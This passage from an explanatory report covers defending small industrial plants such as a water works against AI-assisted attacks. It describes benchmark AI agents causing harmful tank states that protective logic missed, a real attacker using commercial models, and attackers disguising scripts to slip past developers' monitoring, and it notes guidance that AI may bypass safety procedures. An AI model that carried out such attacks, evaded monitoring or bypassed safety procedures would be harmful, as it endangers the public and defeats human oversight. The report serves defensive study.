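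Manufacturers could do more than individual owners. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide for buyers of industrial equipment, notes that attackers can exploit weak authentication and default passwords across many victims, and that such products are costly for owners to defend. If a manufacturer ships its next controller without a default password, every buyer benefits. But a controller bought today without proper authentication may still be running in 2040.

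BlackBerry's further claim that authentication could have detected and prevented the Industroyer attack is doubtful. The attackers worked from inside the network with stolen passwords, and in the previous year's blackout they had used the utilities' own control software. A controller would accept a correctly signed command from a legitimate computer that an intruder had taken over.

Limits on permitted commands are meant to work even when attackers learn a site quickly. *PLCBench* suggests restricting which values each user can change, and rejecting changes that conflict with the state of the process. Birch's controller could refuse to start the pump while the tank is full, even if the command came from the engineer's own laptop. The researchers did not test this or any other defence they propose. An attacker might also remove the rule, as intruders at one American site did when they loaded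 a program that overrode the site's safe limits. The rule therefore has to be in a separate device, or in a program that nobody can replace remotely. Some controllers have a key switch that blocks remote program changes, but engineers at a factory that changes its program every week may be tempted to leave the switch unlocked.

### Designing out the worst outcome

Alder's float switch cuts the pump's power however well the attacker understands the plant. But a safety device only helps if it responds to the danger the attack creates. The processes in *PLCBench* had protective logic, and agents often caused the intended harm without triggering it or in spite of it. In the single tank, the protection acted only at a level somewhat higher than the one the agents needed. In the heated tank, it responded to a high level by adjusting the water flow but not the heater, so the tank could stay both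 too full and too hot. In the linked tanks, it responded to an extreme level in one of the upper tanks but not to the harmful combination of levels in the lower ones.

The researchers wrote this protection into the same controllers that the agents were attacking, so the results don't show how a separate float switch would have performed. They do show that attackers can still cause other harmful states when a protection only guards against single extreme readings. Keeping safety systems off the network also matters. Triton's operators could reach a safety system because it was on a network, and the Siemens equipment that attackers have recently targeted includes safety controllers.

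Consequence-driven engineering starts from the harm and works backwards. Idaho National Laboratory developed the best-known version. Engineers first decide which physical outcomes the organisation could not tolerate. They then trace the equipment, people and suppliers involved in each outcome and work out how an attacker could cause it. Finally, they change the design so that the attack can't produce that outcome, or so that staff can stop it in time.

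At Alder, the worst outcome is probably poisoned water, not an overflowing tank. If the water works adds chlorine from a large store, a hijacked dosing pump could add far too much. The engineers could fit a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed, or feed the existing pump from a small tank that staff refill by hand each day. Then even an attacker who controlled every computer at the site couldn't poison the town with chlorine. The attacker could still turn the chlorine off, so Alder would also need an independent sensor that shuts the outlet when the water contains too little chlorine.

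No published trial appears to compare attacks on plants with and without such changes. The case for the method rests on physics, since a small pump can't deliver more than its capacity. But engineers can remove only the dangers they think of, and the combinations in *PLCBench* show how easily they can miss one. The method also costs much less at the design stage than in a working plant, where replacing a pump may require a shutdown, and a refinery may go years between shutdowns. However, a good design can be reused across sites, just as an attack can. An integrator that serves thirty towns could work out the smaller pump size once and fit that pump in all of them.

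Safety equipment does little against an attacker who only wants to stop the plant, because a safe shutdown is still an outage. Defence against that attacker depends on how quickly staff can restore service.

### Could staff run the plant by hand?

SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know. The 15% figure reached many readers through the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which quoted the survey correctly and was published on 17 November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

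The 85% includes respondents who answered "don't know", so it is not the share who could not do it. Many of them may work in security and never run the process themselves. Excluding them, a quarter of respondents said they were fully capable. The survey also combines very different industries. Staff can work a town's pumps by hand for days, while some chemical processes need constant automatic correction. The figure is therefore weak evidence about water works in particular, and since the answers are opinions, the true share could be higher or lower.

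In a separate SANS survey, executives were far more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62% of them expected to rely on manual controls for a time. But they were asked about an easier case, in which the attack leaves the industrial controls alone. Hinton (2026) adds in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that SANS did not say how many executives took part and that seven security vendors sponsored the research.

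Forty-eight hours may not be long enough anyway. In 42% of the ransomware incidents that respondents reported, the facility or system was down for more than a week. In non-binding guidance for CI Fortify, an initiative announced in May 2026, CISA asks operators to plan to run cut off from outside networks "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and to practise replacing equipment or switching to manual control. It also asks them to assume that intruders are already in the OT network and that telephone, internet and suppliers may fail, as Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) explains.

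Few organisations practise enough to know whether they could do this. Hinton reports that 29% test their plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. Only 58% of programmes require drills to include plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to turn the valves. Among organisations that test every year and include control systems in their continuity plans, 46% expect to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Testing may have made them faster, or organisations that have the money to test may also have better equipment and more staff.

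Recovery also depends on a few experienced people. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

A small utility can make useful preparations without spending much, by keeping an offline copy of the control program, a spare controller and printed instructions for running the pumps by hand. Even an attacker who has learned everything about the plant can't delete a copy kept in a locked drawer, so staff can still compare the running program with it to find changes an intruder made.

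### What AI developers can do

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can make an attack harder before it reaches any plant. They usually start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model, why, and at which step its help would matter most. They then set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as closer monitoring or restricted access.

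Leading developers do not seem to treat industrial attacks as a distinct risk when they set these thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of AI developers, gives destructive attacks on critical infrastructure as an example worst-case scenario. But the thresholds it collects are about hacking in general. Most concern whether a model could help people with limited skills carry out sophisticated attacks, or carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also watches for models that can discover unknown software flaws. The thresholds listed for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as they stood in February 2026, do not mention industrial systems.

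This gap may make little difference for the strongest models, because a model that can attack a plant will probably cross a general hacking threshold first. It matters more for weaker models, which could be dangerous to poorly protected plants while remaining below the thresholds. Meta's first threshold concerns breaking into a well-protected corporate network, which an attack on a small water works may not require. The agents in *PLCBench* mostly sent commands that the controllers accepted, without needing a software flaw.

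The Forum also notes that most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for skilled, well-funded groups. Yet government-linked groups probably carried out most of the serious industrial attacks on record. A threshold for industrial systems could instead be based on how reliably a model causes a lasting physical effect at plants it has never seen, and how much each attack costs. That would cover both kinds of attacker, but it would require the varied tests that hardly anyone has run yet.

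Monitoring is difficult for AI developers because an attacker's request can look like a technician's. Both might ask for a program that reads values from a pump controller, and the attackers in the Siemens case disguised their scripts as monitoring tools. A long series of requests may reveal more than a single message, for example if one account tries the same script on controllers in twenty towns. But the attacker in Monterrey used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company could see the whole operation from its own records. Developers could reserve detailed industrial help for verified utilities and integrators, but small utilities, which need the help most, might find it hardest to get verified.

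These safeguards can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model privately, or who needs no AI at all. ExecutiveBiz reports Booz Allen's argument that weaker models can also do real harm when attackers give them suitable tools and memory. *CritBench*'s results with ready-made tools support this, at least for simulated substations. Developers' safeguards are still worth having because they give operators a few months to prepare.

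### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same AI abilities as attackers, but they already have the drawings, the control program and permission to inspect the equipment. An AI model can therefore help them look for weaknesses without guessing at addresses or experimenting on a live process.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried this on a simulated water treatment plant in the summer of 2025. Its researchers built an agent around Anthropic's Claude that turns a written description of an attack into a working imitation. They run the imitation against an isolated copy of the system, improve the defences, then run it again. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes rebuilding an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, whereas rebuilding a sophisticated attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of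 dollars. When one of the prepared tools failed, Claude found another known method, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

PNNL describes the three hours as the time needed to defend against the attack, but Anthropic more accurately says it took that long to reconstruct it. A reconstruction only shows what needs fixing, and the repair may still have to wait for the next planned outage, so faster testing helps defenders less than one might expect from the figures. The test also used Claude Sonnet 4, which is long out of date, and newer models should do better for both attackers and defenders.

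At many plants, defensive AI would have little data to analyse. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Of the cases Dragos handled in 2025, 30% began with a hunch that something was wrong, and usually nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. In the SANS survey, 43% of respondents cited budget as the main barrier to expanding their detection systems. AI could reduce what plants spend on analysts, but they would still have to buy and install the equipment that collects the data.

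Defenders can also use decoys to mislead attackers. Booz Allen planted false passwords and services in a test network and combined them with automatic responses, such as disconnecting a computer. In two-hour tests, this cut AI attackers' coverage of the network by more than 95%. Booz Allen sells a product based on the idea and did not describe the test network as industrial. Once attackers have learned to recognise a decoy, defenders can change it, unlike an obscure protocol. The automatic responses are riskier at a plant than in an office because disconnecting the wrong computer could leave operators unable to see the process.

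The same caution applies to any AI that plants add to their control systems. Robert Lee of Dragos argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor it (*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, 2026). CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that a model of the process can become less accurate over time, and that AI may bypass safety procedures. Alder could avoid most of this risk by giving an AI model copies of its data and drawings but no connection to the PLC. A mistaken answer would then affect the pump only if an engineer acted on it.
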